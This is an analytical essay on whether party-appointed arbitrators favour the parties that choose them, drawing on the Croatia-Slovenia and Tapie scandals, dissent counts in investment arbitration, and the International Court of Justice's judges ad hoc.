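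Comparing similar cases under the two voting rules would be more telling. If needing a majority distorts awards, the distortion should be smaller where the chair can decide alone. Researchers could also compare the chair's first draft with the final award. Derains advises chairs who suspect a colleague of partiality to bring a draft to the deliberations, hold a vote on every point and keep minutes, so the evidence must exist in some cases, but deliberations are secret.

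### Concessions on costs and interest

A chair who can decide alone may still want all three signatures on the award. The line's appointee can therefore bargain with her even though she doesn't need his vote. He can offer not to dissent if she makes each company pay its own lawyers or chooses a lower rate of interest.

Such a concession can be worth a fair amount. On damages of $60 million, four years of simple interest comes to $12 million at 5% and $7.2 million at 3%. The lower rate saves the paying party $4.8 million and leaves the damages at the amount the chair thought right. A study that compared only damages awarded with damages claimed would miss this trade.

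Hard evidence that arbitrators make these trades is lacking. Weber and colleagues quote the arbitration lawyer James Carter on a "suspicion" that costs, which tribunals decide at the end of a case, become part of the bargaining over the overall result. They offer no data, and they regard bargaining of any kind as uncommon in international arbitration. Arbitrators do have the opportunity, because most rules give tribunals wide discretion over costs and national practice varies. The loser normally pays in France, Canada and Australia, while each side bears its own costs in the United States, so an arbitrator can give a respectable reason for almost any split. Weber and colleagues want tribunals to explain their decisions on costs more fully, which would at least make a purely tactical concession harder to justify.

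### Who chooses the chair

If the appointees' biases largely cancel out, any bias the chair has directly affects the award. In the example, replacing a chair who favors $60 million with one who favors $30 million costs the yard $30 million if the chair may decide alone and $45 million if she needs a majority. Each company has good reason to care more about who presides than about its own appointee.

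When the two party-appointed arbitrators choose the chair, one of them can help the party that appointed him by steering the choice toward someone likely to see things its way, and still behave impeccably at the hearing. The other arbitrator can refuse a candidate, which should keep out obvious sympathizers but is less useful against a leaning that only one of them knows about.

If they can't agree on a chair, an institution usually chooses one. Gaukrodger (2018) calls this the most important role of such institutions in *Appointing Authorities and the Selection of Arbitrators in Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. At ICSID, the secretary-general may first propose candidates in a ballot. If that fails, ICSID's chairman, who is the president of the World Bank, makes the final choice. The ICC generally asks one of its national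 committees for a name, but it may appoint someone directly when a party is a state, and the chair normally can't share a nationality with any party.

The governments that discussed Gaukrodger's work were interested in the incentives that competition for cases creates for arbitral institutions. Since investors bring nearly all investment claims, institutions might be tempted to appoint chairs whom investors like, though this is a possibility, not a finding.

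Polanco Lazo and Desilvestro summarize several attempts to link chairs' backgrounds to results in investment cases. Anton Strezhnev studied 261 ICSID arbitrations, 180 of which had reached a decision. Investors were about 25% more likely to win when the chair came from an advanced economy and had worked in government than when the chair had worked only in private practice or academia. Michael Waibel and Yanhui Wu, with data on 500 arbitrators, found that decisions closely followed the arbitrators' policy preferences and only weakly followed an outside measure of legal strength. Decisions leaned toward one side when the chair's preferences were closer to those of the arbitrators that side often appoints. The shipyard example predicts this, but it would also happen if the chair voted her own views and the colleague whose views were closer to hers agreed.

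Susan Franck, however, found in 2009 no significant overall relationship between outcomes and the development status of the chair's home country. Polanco Lazo and Desilvestro studied 541 arbitrators and concluded that, with some exceptions, experience and personal characteristics did not decisively influence results.

Parties and institutions don't assign chairs at random, so chairs with government experience may have sat in cases that investors were more likely to win. The weak link between legal strength and results is also hard to interpret, because the merits of a dispute are difficult to measure from outside. A poor measure would correlate weakly with the results even if every chair had applied the law faithfully.

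## Case reports of interviews, pressure and leaks between parties and their arbitrators

Researchers can count awards and votes, but they rarely learn what a party and its arbitrator say in private. Lawyers call it ex parte contact when a decision-maker communicates with one party in the other's absence. The objection is that the absent party can't answer what it didn't hear. The same problem arises when a business gives an AI model instructions hidden from the people who talk to it. A handful of ex parte contacts with arbitrators have become public, and critics of party appointment repeatedly cite the same few. Rogers recounts four of them.

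### Roosevelt's letters

In 1903 a tribunal met to settle the border between Alaska and Canada, which the United States had left uncertain when it bought Alaska from Russia in 1867. Canada stood to lose an outlet to the sea from the Yukon gold fields. Britain, which still controlled Canada's foreign affairs, and the United States each appointed three members. Lord Alverstone, a British appointee, presided, but the tribunal had no neutral member to break a tie. Each side therefore needed the vote of at least one of the other's appointees to win.

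The members were supposed to be impartial jurists. President Theodore Roosevelt chose Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who was known for his hostility to Britain; George Turner, a former senator who had publicly endorsed the American position; and Elihu Root, Roosevelt's own secretary of war. During the case, Roosevelt sent the three men "personal and confidential" letters about the result he wanted. Root reportedly relayed to Washington the private opinion of the case that one of the British arbitrators had given during social visits to his country house. The international lawyer Philip Jessup later documented the letters.

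The United States won most of what it wanted, by four votes to two. All three Americans voted for their own side, and Alverstone, the English chief justice, cast the deciding vote. Many Canadians suspected that he had put Britain's friendship with the United States ahead of the evidence, so his vote is not a clear example of neutrality either.

The letters are weak evidence that pressure changes votes, because Lodge and Turner hardly needed persuading. Roosevelt had already got most of what he wanted by appointing them. Root is more troubling, because he was seriously committed to international justice and still behaved as part of one party's government.

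### The judge and the Justice Department

Loewen, a Canadian funeral company, lost a jury trial in Mississippi and faced a judgment of $500 million. To delay payment while it appealed, it needed a bond for 125% of that amount, which it said it could not raise. It settled for $175 million paid over time, worth about $85 million at the time of the settlement, according to a government memo in the Clinton Library's *NAFTA Arbitration Claim Loewen Group Inc*. Loewen then brought a claim against the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), arguing that the Mississippi courts had treated it unjustly.

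The United States appointed Abner Mikva, a former federal judge. In December 2004, after the case was over, Mikva described his appointment at a law school symposium. He had met Justice Department lawyers before he agreed to serve and before the tribunal was complete, when he understood that he could still talk to the parties. One of the lawyers told him, "You know, judge, if we lose this case, we could lose NAFTA." Mikva replied that if the lawyer wanted to put pressure on him, that did it, and asked why the case mattered so much. The lawyer mentioned damages of $300 million or $400 million and a part of the treaty that he bet Mikva had never noticed.

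The tribunal ruled for the United States in June 2003. The Department of Justice announced that the decision was unanimous and that Loewen had failed to pursue other remedies available under American law. The result surprised some people because the arbitrators had called the Mississippi trial a "disgrace" and a "miscarriage of justice," as IAReporter's *Looking Back* notes.

In Rogers's retelling, government lawyers deliberately pressured Mikva by indicating that the United States would withdraw from NAFTA if it lost. Mikva's own account is milder. "We could lose NAFTA" may have been a prediction about politics in Congress, and his reply sounds at least half joking. Loewen's own appointee also voted against Loewen, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had told him that the treaty depended on it. The story is good evidence that a party said something improper to its future arbitrator, but only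 weak evidence that the remark decided the case. It is still disturbing that one arbitrator had heard from one side about the consequences of a loss before the hearing, while the other side had no chance to reply.

### The recorded calls

Croatia and Slovenia agreed in 2009 to arbitrate their land and sea border. Slovenia, which had been holding up Croatia's entry into the European Union over the dispute, lifted its reservations in return. The two governments jointly chose three of the five arbitrators, including the tribunal's president, Gilbert Guillaume, a former president of the International Court of Justice. Slovenia then appointed Jernej Sekolec, and Croatia appointed Budislav Vukas. Every arbitrator signed a declaration of impartiality and independence, and the terms of appointment prohibited ex parte contact about the case.

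After the hearing ended in June 2014, the arbitrators began deliberating in secret. In at least two telephone calls, in November 2014 and January 2015, Sekolec discussed those deliberations with Simona Drenik, one of Slovenia's two agents. The tribunal later had the recordings translated and quoted them in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2016).

Sekolec told Drenik which issues he thought the tribunal would decide for Slovenia and which against it. They also planned how to win over his colleagues. Sekolec was due to have dinner with one of them, Bruno Simma, and Drenik advised him to mention a doubt casually so that Simma might raise it himself. Guillaume would wonder about the point if Sekolec raised it. Drenik also offered to prepare material that Sekolec could present as his own. She wanted to copy the text into new files on his computer so that her name would not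 appear as the author.

*Excerpts from Recordings of Conversations* (2015), by Croatia's Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs, contains longer passages, though Croatia was a party to the dispute and selected and translated them itself. In one, Sekolec says that Guillaume took him aside during a coffee break and told him he was pushing very hard even though Slovenia had got what it needed at sea. If this is accurate, Guillaume, the tribunal's president, had noticed Sekolec's partisanship, as defenders of party appointment predict a good chair will. He evidently did not know that Slovenia was helping to write the arguments.

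The first public sign of trouble came in April 2015 when Slovenia's foreign minister, according to Croatia, told a television interviewer that he had unofficial information about what the tribunal would decide. Croatia demanded an explanation, and Slovenia denied having any informal channel to the tribunal. On July 22, a Croatian newspaper and a Serbian one published the recordings without explaining who had made them.

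Sekolec and Drenik both resigned. Slovenia replaced Sekolec with Ronny Abraham, the sitting president of the International Court of Justice, who stepped down three days later. Vukas also resigned, giving the same reasons Croatia gave for withdrawing from the arbitration. He added in a television interview that he had to resign because the country that had appointed him was withdrawing. Nobody accused Vukas of leaking anything, but an arbitrator owes the same duties to both states, so one state's withdrawal is no obvious reason for him to resign.

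Guillaume appointed a Norwegian and a Swiss to the empty seats, and the tribunal had to decide whether it could continue. It found that Sekolec and Drenik had acted in "blatant violation" of the rules. Slovenia argued that Drenik had exceeded her authority, but the tribunal held the state responsible for what its agent did. Even so, it ruled in June 2016 that the damage could be repaired. Sekolec had submitted two documents, but one never reached the other arbitrators and the other contained only facts and arguments the parties had already put forward. The tribunal promised to disregard the notes Sekolec and Vukas had circulated, and offered to consider reopening the oral hearing. In its view, Slovenia could have gained at most extra emphasis on points already in the record.

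*Arbitration No Matter What* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2017) criticized the tribunal's review as much too narrow. The tribunal had examined two documents and some remarks at meetings, but the recordings also suggested that Slovenian officials had seen and commented on draft text for the final award. Slovenia admitted that Drenik had received draft summaries of the parties' arguments, though it said Sekolec had made no comments on them.

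The critic has a point, because emphasis can matter a great deal when five people are weighing old land registers against evidence of who actually governed a village. Sekolec and Drenik clearly thought it was worth the risk. Guillaume, Simma and Vaughan Lowe, whom Sekolec had tried to influence, stayed on and made up a majority of the new tribunal. But they had also listened to Vukas, and they knew the record well.

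The tribunal's final award in 2017 gave Slovenia about 80% of the disputed Bay of Piran, according to STA's *Arbitration Slovenia-Croatia border finally set*. Shares of two-thirds and three-quarters had come up in the recorded calls. Slovenia therefore did at least as well on this point without Sekolec, which suggests it didn't need his help, unless that help had a lasting effect on the three arbitrators who remained.

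The scandal also did Slovenia serious harm because Croatia has refused to carry out the award. According to the Government of Slovenia, the EU's Court of Justice decided that it had no jurisdiction over Slovenia's complaint. In May 2024, Slovenia was still calling on Croatia to help mark the land border, according to its *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs on the ECtHR* (2024).

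A similar leak had occurred in *Pey Casado v. Chile*, an investment case that the tribunal discussed. An arbitrator gave the party that appointed him part of the president's draft decision on jurisdiction. He resigned, and the reconstituted tribunal showed the draft to the other side and held a further hearing on specific questions before it ruled. Tribunals can partly remedy a leak discovered in time, although the party that received the information still has it.

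### The Tapie award

The problem in the Tapie case surfaced five years after the award. Bernard Tapie, a French businessman and politician, sold his stake in Adidas in 1993 through a subsidiary of the bank Crédit Lyonnais. The buyers included another of the bank's subsidiaries, and on the same day they gave Robert Louis-Dreyfus's company an option to buy the shares for about two-thirds more than they had paid. The liquidators of Tapie's businesses sued. By then CDR, a state-backed company, had taken over the bank's bad assets and the related lawsuits.

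In November 2007 the two sides dropped the court cases and submitted their disputes to three arbitrators, all named in the agreement. Tapie chose Pierre Estoup. In July 2008 the tribunal unanimously awarded €240 million plus interest, and another €45 million for moral harm to Tapie and his wife. Wolters Kluwer's *The Tapie saga* puts the total at about €400 million.

CDR did not ask a court to annul the award until June 2013, which was far too late. But that month it gained access to a criminal investigation file and used what it found to request revision, an exceptional remedy against a judgment or award obtained by fraud. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Paris Court of Appeals Annuls Unanimous €403 Million Award*, the court found that Estoup had concealed "old, close and repeated links" with Tapie and his lead lawyer.

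The decision, published as Cour d'appel de Paris' *Sentence arbitrale (affaire Tapie)* (2015), also describes how he took control of the procedure, presented the dispute from one side and steered his colleagues' thinking toward Tapie's interests. The Permanent Court of Arbitration adds that he prepared the tribunal's terms of reference, drafted its questions to the parties and wrote most of the award. The court withdrew the award, even though all three arbitrators had signed it, because one had deceived the other two.

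In December 2015 the same court decided the underlying dispute, rejected the claims against CDR and ordered the repayment of €404.6 million. In the criminal case, a trial court acquitted the arbitrator in 2019, but an appeal court convicted him of fraud in 2021 and sentenced him to three years in prison and a €300,000 fine (Cour de cassation, 2023). The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, partly overturned the appeal judgment in June 2023.

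Sekolec argued hard for his side, and Guillaume apparently told him to ease off. In the Tapie arbitration, by contrast, Estoup did the drafting, which overworked colleagues tend to welcome, and won the votes of both other arbitrators. Critics of the theory that hired guns lose their influence worry about subtle partisans like him. Voting records can also miss such partisanship, since a count of the Tapie votes would show three arbitrators in agreement.

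### Why nobody can count the failures

These cases show that party appointment can fail badly, even with distinguished arbitrators, signed declarations and clear rules. They also give some idea of how it fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

A historian's research exposed the first case, and Mikva himself told the story of the second. The third came out through recordings that Slovenia believes were made illegally, and the fourth through a criminal investigation. No arbitrator disclosed any of these contacts when he should have. The known cases don't show how common improper contacts are, since ten public cases could be all that occurred or 1% of 1,000. Arbitrators who leak deliberations carefully are also less likely to be caught.

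The known cases are also unusual. Two were disputes between states over territory, where national feeling runs high, and Loewen's claim threatened a major trade treaty. Two companies in a dispute over a late ship may not behave the same way, though they have less reason to fear press coverage.

ACC Docket's *Meeting in the Middle*, an article for corporate lawyers, cites a survey in which 88.9% of experienced arbitrators thought that at least some party appointees were predisposed toward the party that chose them. About 27% thought this happened at least half the time. These impressions concern predisposition in general, which an arbitrator can have without ever speaking to the party in private.

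### What an interview may cover

Some ex parte contact is proper. A party needs to know whether a candidate is available, so its lawyers often interview candidates before the appointment. ACC Docket lists subjects that two arbitration lawyers, Doak Bishop and Lucy Reed, considered suitable for these interviews.

Suppose the shipyard is thinking of appointing Costa:

1. Its lawyer begins with the names of the companies, their lawyers and the likely witnesses, so that Costa can check for conflicts of interest. If she has ties to any of them, she discloses them, and the conversation may end there.
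2. He tells her roughly when the hearing will take place and how long it will last, and asks whether she has the time.
3. He outlines the dispute in a few sentences: a ship arrived late, and the parties disagree about a clause on bad weather. Costa needs this much to judge whether she is competent to decide it.
4. They go through her background, including her publications, earlier cases as an arbitrator and any testimony as an expert witness. Confidentiality limits what she can reveal about the cases.
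5. They may discuss who would make a good presiding arbitrator.

The lawyer must not explain why the yard ought to win or ask Costa how she would read the clause. He also must not ask for a promise, and she should end the interview if he tries. Some candidates refuse to be interviewed.

The main professional texts differ slightly on what a lawyer may discuss with a prospective arbitrator. The International Bar Association's Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest, revised in 2024, treat a first contact as harmless and do not require its disclosure if it was limited to the candidate's availability and qualifications or to possible chairs. The lawyer may give a basic understanding of the case but may not otherwise discuss its merits or procedure. The association's 2013 guidelines on party representation, which are addressed to lawyers, permit a general description of the dispute but not questions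 about the candidate's views on its substance. They also let a lawyer consult an arbitrator already appointed about the choice of chair.

The London-based Chartered Institute of Arbitrators has a guideline on interviews that is stricter about the outline of a case, ruling out discussion of the specific facts behind the dispute as well as the parties' arguments and the merits. UNCITRAL's 2023 code of conduct for arbitrators in investment disputes also rules out procedural or substantive issues that a candidate can reasonably expect to come up. The exception is American non-neutral arbitrators under Canon X, who may discuss almost anything with the party that appointed them once they have announced that they will do so.

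None of these texts would have allowed the warning to Mikva, since "we could lose NAFTA" has nothing to do with his availability or expertise. Questions about procedure are harder to judge. ACC Docket encourages companies to ask how a candidate handles requests for documents, and whether she tends to put fairness ahead of legal technicalities. These are reasonable questions for anyone who will run a hearing, but if the yard's case depends on documents held by the line, even a general question about disclosure comes close to asking for a ruling in advance.

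According to ACC Docket, 86% of respondents to the 2012 Queen Mary and White & Case survey considered interviews with arbitrators appropriate or sometimes appropriate. The question was whether interviews are proper, so the answers do not measure how many lawyers conduct them.

Even an interview that follows the rules helps a party find a sympathetic arbitrator. The yard's lawyer may ask Costa for her publications, from which he will learn what he may not ask her directly. The arbitration specialist Martin Hunter, quoted in ACC Docket, said that he looked for "the maximum predisposition towards my client, but with the minimum appearance of bias." A lawyer with that aim can obey all the interview rules, which are meant to prevent bargains and private argument.

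## Voting records in investment arbitration

If lawyers find arbitrators predisposed toward their clients, the arbitrators' votes should show it. Most commercial awards are confidential, but many investment awards are public, and an arbitrator who disagrees with the other two may attach a separate opinion. The opinion is a dissent if it rejects the majority's result, and a concurrence if it accepts the result but adds to the reasons or differs from them. Since 2009, researchers have counted these opinions to find out whether party-appointed arbitrators favor the parties that chose them.

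### Thirty-four out of thirty-four

In *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, Van den Berg (2015) defended a survey he had completed six years earlier. It covered about 150 investment awards and decisions by three-member tribunals on which each side had appointed one arbitrator. In 34 cases, or about 22%, a party-appointed arbitrator wrote a separate opinion, and in all 34 that arbitrator was the losing side's appointee.

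If appointment had nothing to do with dissent, each of the 34 opinions would be equally likely to come from either side's appointee. The chance that the loser's appointee would write all of them would then be one half to the 34th power, or about 6 in 100 billion. The true chance is somewhat higher if a few arbitrators wrote several of the opinions, but luck is still not a serious explanation. Commercial cases show the same pattern. Rogers cites the arbitrator Alan Redfern's count of dissents in ICC cases in 2001. In all 22 where he could identify the dissenter, the opinion favored the party that had appointed that arbitrator.

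The survey's definition of a loser makes its result look a little clearer than it is. It counted a side as losing if it lost "in whole or in part." When an investor claims $100 million and wins $40 million, both sides have lost in part, so an opinion by either appointee would fit the pattern. Only the content of the opinion can then show whether it favored the appointing party. Van den Berg also reported that nearly all the dissents did, but this relied on his reading of them, and his critics disagreed with some of his judgments.

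### What counts as a dissent

Brower and Rosenberg argued that at least five of the 34 opinions van den Berg counted as dissents were either concurrences or did nothing for the appointing party. Rogers (2014), in *The Politics of International Investment Arbitrators*, calculated that reclassifying those five would reduce the share of dissents favoring the appointing party from nearly 100% to about 85%.

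That correction is misleading. It keeps the five opinions in the total as if they were dissents, but counts them against the pattern because they favored nobody. If they are concurrences, they don't belong in the count, and all 29 remaining dissents favored the appointing party. Only opinions that went against the appointing party would weaken the pattern. Brower and Rosenberg said some did, while van den Berg reviewed their examples and found it arguable whether any did. Rogers also suggested the sample might be too small to rule out chance, but even if all five opinions had favored the opposing party, a split of 29 to 5 or more lopsided would occur by chance only about twice in 100,000 tries.

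Data from another legal scholar, Sergio Puig, raise the same issue. According to Rogers, Puig classified 54 separate opinions, of which 19 favored no clear side and the other 35, or 65%, all favored the appointing party. That share is well below van den Berg's figure, but Puig found no party-appointed arbitrator who had dissented against the appointing party.

Some of the disputed opinions concerned minor points. In *Wena v. Egypt*, Egypt's appointee was not persuaded that interest should compound quarterly, but agreed with the rest of the award against Egypt, including the use of compound interest. In *Salini v. Jordan*, the majority divided the tribunal's costs equally, while Jordan's appointee would have made the claimants pay two-thirds. Van den Berg called the sum at stake "peanuts" and asked why anyone would write separately about it.

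Rogers's defense is convincing for *Wena*. When all three arbitrators sign an award without comment, the loser may wonder whether the other two outvoted its appointee. Egypt learned that its own appointee had read the case closely and agreed with everything except the compounding, which makes the loss easier to accept and the award harder to challenge. The defense is less convincing for *Salini*, where the appointee argued for moving some of the bill from the appointing party to its opponent.

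### How often the loser's appointee goes along

Brower and Rosenberg also pointed out that party appointees wrote no separate opinion in 78% of the cases, and they thought this alone should minimize any concern. Van den Berg replied that the remaining 22% is high compared with about 8% in commercial arbitration, and that the commercial rate was falling while the investment rate was rising. He feared that dissent was becoming "mandatory," meaning that parties now expected it from their appointees whenever they lost.

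Rogers asked what dissent rate would be normal, and the answer depends heavily on the comparison. Three-judge panels on American federal appeals courts dissent in about 10% of published decisions. At the European Court of Human Rights, about 13% of judgments had at least one dissent, but about 42% of those that contributed significantly to its case law did. Brower and Rosenberg preferred a comparison with national supreme courts, for which they cited rates from 25% to 62%. Those courts have more members, so unanimity is harder to reach. Investment tribunals often face new questions under vague treaties, with no binding precedent, so one would expect them to disagree more than an ordinary appeals panel.

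Van den Berg had the stronger argument in this exchange when he replied that the parties to a case don't appoint the judges of the United States Supreme Court. He objected to who dissents, and a low dissent rate doesn't answer that objection, because dissents can be rare and still all favor the party that appointed the dissenter.

The 78% is relevant to a different claim, that party-appointed arbitrators always side with the party that appointed them. If they did, the loser's appointee would object in nearly every case, but in about 116 of the 150 cases that arbitrator published no objection. Rogers also noticed that van den Berg had mentioned in passing at least seven dissents by arbitrators whom no party had appointed. If a presiding arbitrator dissented, the two party appointees must have agreed on the result. The loser's appointee could have joined the presiding arbitrator and won the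 point for the party that appointed him, but he voted against that party. Unless he got something in exchange, this is some of the best evidence in the record that an appointee can be impartial, though seven cases are very few.

Later counts don't support the fear of mandatory dissent. Rogers reports dissents in 12 of 70 ICSID awards from 2011 to 2014, about 17%, and cites a finding by the political scientist Anton Strezhnev that roughly 80% of ICSID's final awards from 1972 to April 2015 were unanimous. Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, found dissents in 14% of investment cases decided by 2022, including cases outside ICSID. In their data, the rate was fairly steady for cases begun before 2016 and dropped sharply for later ones. Part of that drop may not be real, because cases that divide a tribunal could take longer, and some may still have been pending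 in 2022.

### Whether a shared outlook is enough

Brower and Rosenberg explained the dissents mainly by a shared outlook. Van den Berg accepted that this might account for a number of them but doubted that it could explain them all, and he called the phrase "a doubtful euphemism."

A modest difference in outlook could lead the losing side's appointee to write every dissent, even if all three arbitrators are honest and none holds an extreme view. Suppose an investor's claim depends on how broadly the tribunal reads a treaty. The investor's appointee reads it slightly more broadly than the presiding arbitrator, and the state's appointee reads it slightly more narrowly. If the presiding arbitrator finds the treaty broad enough to cover the claim, so does the investor's appointee, and only the state's appointee can dissent. If she finds it too narrow, only the investor's appointee can dissent.

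This requires the parties to choose well. If they put their appointees on the wrong side of the presiding arbitrator in 5% of the cases that split, there would still be about a 17% chance of 34 dissents without an exception. At an error rate of 20%, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000. A rate near 5% is hard to achieve but believable, given how closely lawyers study candidates. Rogers argued that if appointees regularly dissented in favor of the opponent, the parties would be doing an exceptionally poor job of selecting them.

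Other researchers have since found exceptions, which makes selection easier to believe as an explanation:

- Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay (2020), in *A question of impartiality*, studied 117 dissents by 87 arbitrators. The losing party's appointees dissented roughly three times as often as the other arbitrators. It made no significant difference whether an investor or a state had appointed them.
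- Peinhardt and Miller looked only at each arbitrator's first dissent. It favored the investor in 70% of cases when an investor had made the appointment, and the state in 76% when a state had.

The second result would mean that about a quarter of first dissents favored the other side, which is the kind of opinion van den Berg had said he could not find. Peinhardt and Miller suggest that the difference comes from the sample or from how they coded the opinions. They also write elsewhere that almost all dissents in their data favor the appointing party, which is hard to reconcile with 70% and 76%. It is well established that dissents tend to favor the appointing party, but the measured rate depends on who reads the opinions.

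Selection, an affiliation effect or a reappointment incentive would each make the losing party's appointee more likely to dissent, and a count of dissents by side can't distinguish among the three.

The content of the opinions offers slight evidence about why arbitrators might favor the party that appointed them. Investors and states research candidates' views on treaty clauses and defenses, but they are unlikely to choose anyone for his views on quarterly compounding. A dissent about how to divide costs therefore fits affiliation or incentive better than selection for views on particular issues, although an arbitrator with a general sympathy for states might also favor them on costs. In *RosInvestCo v. Russia*, an arbitrator agreed with his colleagues that a treaty article gave them no jurisdiction, but added that this should not be taken as his opinion on similar clauses in other cases.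 Van den Berg asked whether he was worried about future appointments. He may have been, or he may have wanted to keep an open mind about clauses he had not yet studied.

Judges in civil-law countries such as France and Germany rarely publish dissents, while judges in common-law countries such as England often do, so legal training might explain which arbitrators dissent. Daphna Kapeliuk tested this in *Dissents in Investment Arbitration* (2022) and found that an arbitrator's legal background seemed unrelated to how often they dissented. She thought this gave some support to the view that the relationship with the appointing party is a main cause of dissent. The support is fairly weak. Legal training might have explained why dissents are rare, but not why they come from the losing party's appointee, so ruling it out doesn't make selection, affiliation or incentive a more likely explanation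 for that pattern.

### Dissent and later appointments

If arbitrators dissent to win more work, those who dissent should get more appointments. Strezhnev tested this in an unpublished 2015 paper, *You Only Dissent Once*. As Rogers summarizes it, Strezhnev found no link between dissenting and later appointments by parties, but arbitrators who dissented were less likely to preside in later cases. On that evidence, dissenting is more likely to hurt an arbitrator's career than to help it.

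Peinhardt and Miller reached a different conclusion with more data. They followed 472 arbitrators through 4,472 appointments between 1993 and 2022. Because investment arbitrators also work as lawyers and expert witnesses in other cases, they recorded which of six roles the person had in each appointment. They compared the roles people held after a first dissent with the roles held in all other appointments, adjusting for gender, government and academic experience, the wealth of the arbitrator's country, the arbitration rules and the year. The table shows how much more or less likely each role was after a first dissent.

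| Role in a later case | Change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Arbitrator appointed by the investor | +11 |
| Arbitrator appointed by the state | +28 |
| Presiding arbitrator | −17 |
| Lawyer for the investor | −10 |
| Lawyer for the state | −8 |
| Expert witness | −4 |

Peinhardt and Miller separated dissents by direction and found that a dissent for the investor was associated with a 19-point rise in appointments by investors, and a dissent for the state with a 27-point rise in appointments by states. They conclude that dissents advertise partisan sympathy but do some harm to the rest of an arbitrator's career. They caution that their results are correlations.

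The changes in the table must add up to zero because the model predicts which role an arbitrator had in each appointment they received. A rise in one role must come with a fall in others, so the model can't show that dissenters got more work. Suppose Costa serves twice a year as a party appointee and twice as a presiding arbitrator. After she dissents, nobody asks her to preside again, but parties still appoint her twice a year. Party appointments have risen from 50% of her work to 100%, although their number hasn't changed and she has lost half her cases.

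This example also fits Strezhnev's results, so the two studies' findings may conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that dissenters preside less often. It is still unclear whether dissenting also brings additional party appointments, and comparing appointments per year before and after a dissent would be a better test.

Arbitrators who mostly sit as party appointees have more chances to dissent for a party than those who mostly preside, and they would probably have kept sitting as party appointees even if they had not dissented. The model adjusts for an arbitrator's background but not for the mix of roles she held before dissenting. A few arbitrators also had well-known leanings before they dissented. Peinhardt and Miller name Charles Brower on the investors' side and Brigitte Stern on the states'. Brower, who argued against van den Berg that such opinions are benign, is credited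 with ten dissents, more than anyone else in the data. The results stay the same without him.

Even if investors do favor arbitrators who have dissented for them, they may only be choosing people who already hold favorable views, since a published dissent shows an arbitrator's views about as clearly as a lawyer could hope. The prospect of reappointment affects neutrality only if arbitrators anticipate it and change their votes to get it, which neither study measured. The loss of chances to preside gives them a reason to do the opposite. According to Peinhardt and Miller, the legal scholar Weijia Rao found that arbitrators tend to vote against their existing reputations, perhaps to appear more neutral. If that is the motive, an arbitrator known for favoring investors would have a career reason to sometimes rule for a state.

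### Influence inside unanimous awards

All these studies depend on what arbitrators chose to publish, and an arbitrator who disagrees with an award may not say so. The loser's appointee has an audience for a dissent, since the party that appointed him would like to read that it should have won. If the winner's appointee privately thinks the tribunal should have ruled the other way, a dissent would not change the award and would annoy the party that chose him, so he may simply sign. Part of van den Berg's pattern could come from this difference. Winners' appointees might disagree with awards more often than the record shows. Their silence would still favor the parties that appointed them, but it would not affect who won.

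Some favoritism changes the award without producing a dissent. Suppose the presiding arbitrator thinks a state owes an investor $60 million, and she wants a unanimous award. The state's appointee offers to sign at $52 million and threatens to dissent at any higher figure. If she agrees, he has saved the state $8 million, and researchers will record that he voted against the party that appointed him. If she refuses, the state pays the full $60 million, and researchers will count his dissent as evidence of partisanship. Counting dissents therefore misses partisan arbitrators who persuade their colleagues to change the award.

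Rogers cites Robert Smit, who asked whether an appointee serves the appointing party better by dissenting or by negotiating a less adverse unanimous award. Peinhardt and Miller note that a judge's threat to dissent can change a decision even if the dissent never appears. Van den Berg, drawing on his experience as an arbitrator, thought such threats often create distrust and tension among the arbitrators. Brower and Rosenberg thought a draft dissent could improve the award by making the majority answer its best arguments. Both effects surely occur, but an outsider who reads only the final award can't tell which occurred in a given case.

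Even an award described as unanimous may not reflect full agreement. In *Siemens v. Argentina*, the award of January 17, 2007 stated that the tribunal had decided unanimously, but two weeks later an arbitrator objected in a separate opinion to the appointment of a damages expert and to the decision on costs. Van den Berg concluded that nobody should attribute the view in a unanimous award to any one of the three arbitrators. He is right, but this also limits what his opponents can infer from the 78% of cases without a separate opinion. Those cases show that the loser's appointee was willing to sign, or at least to stay silent, but not whether he agreed or what he obtained before signing.

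A better approach is to ask whether the choice of arbitrator changes who wins. The Court of Arbitration for Sport suits this question because parties must choose from its closed list, so a researcher can see whom they passed over. Nearly 80% of its cases are appeals, in which the panel either overturns a sports body's decision, at least in part, or leaves it in place. The arbitrators' experience and attitudes affect outcomes, and parties with more money and litigation experience are better at choosing arbitrators to their advantage, as a selection effect would lead us to expect. The two sides' appointments are therefore not equally valuable, since a sports federation that appears before the court every year knows the names on the list far better than an athlete who will appear there once.

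## Voting records of national and ad hoc judges at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice decides disputes between states, and researchers can use its voting records to separate the effect of appointment from that of nationality. National judges are regular members of the Court who hear cases involving their own country without being chosen for those cases, while ad hoc judges sit only because one side named them. The Court also publishes each judge's vote, so researchers don't have to rely on dissents, which among party-appointed arbitrators nearly always favor the appointing party.

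### Article 31

The United Nations General Assembly and Security Council elect the Court's fifteen permanent judges for renewable nine-year terms, and no two may come from the same state. Under article 31 of the Court's Statute, a judge whose own state is a party may still hear the case. If the opposing state has no national on the bench, it may name a judge ad hoc for that case. If neither state has a national on the bench, each may name a judge ad hoc. A judge ad hoc need not be a national of the state that names them, votes on equal terms with the permanent judges and has the same duty of impartiality.

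The rule dates from 1920, when a committee of jurists drafted the statute of the Court's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. Suh's *Voting Behavior of National Judges in International Courts* traces it to the older practice of arbitration between states and notes that the 1945 Statute kept it intact. The committee could have made a judge step aside when his own state was a party, but Lord Phillimore, a member, preferred to give both sides a national judge. He argued that these judges would protect their states' interests and help the Court with questions that required specialized knowledge and depended on differences between legal systems. Later supporters added that states submit to a court more readily if they trust someone on the bench to understand their case.

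Jiménez de Aréchaga (1971), himself a judge at the Court, called judges ad hoc a corollary of the equality of the parties. But equality can't be the whole reason for them, because removing the national judge would also have made the parties equal, and two states without a national on the bench are equal already. Most recent appointments were made in cases where neither state had a national on the bench. In the 18 cases that the Court decided on substantive issues between 2005 and 2016, 35 judges were either nationals of a party or appointed by one, and only two were permanent judges. The case for the other 33 therefore depends largely on Phillimore's second reason and on the states' confidence.

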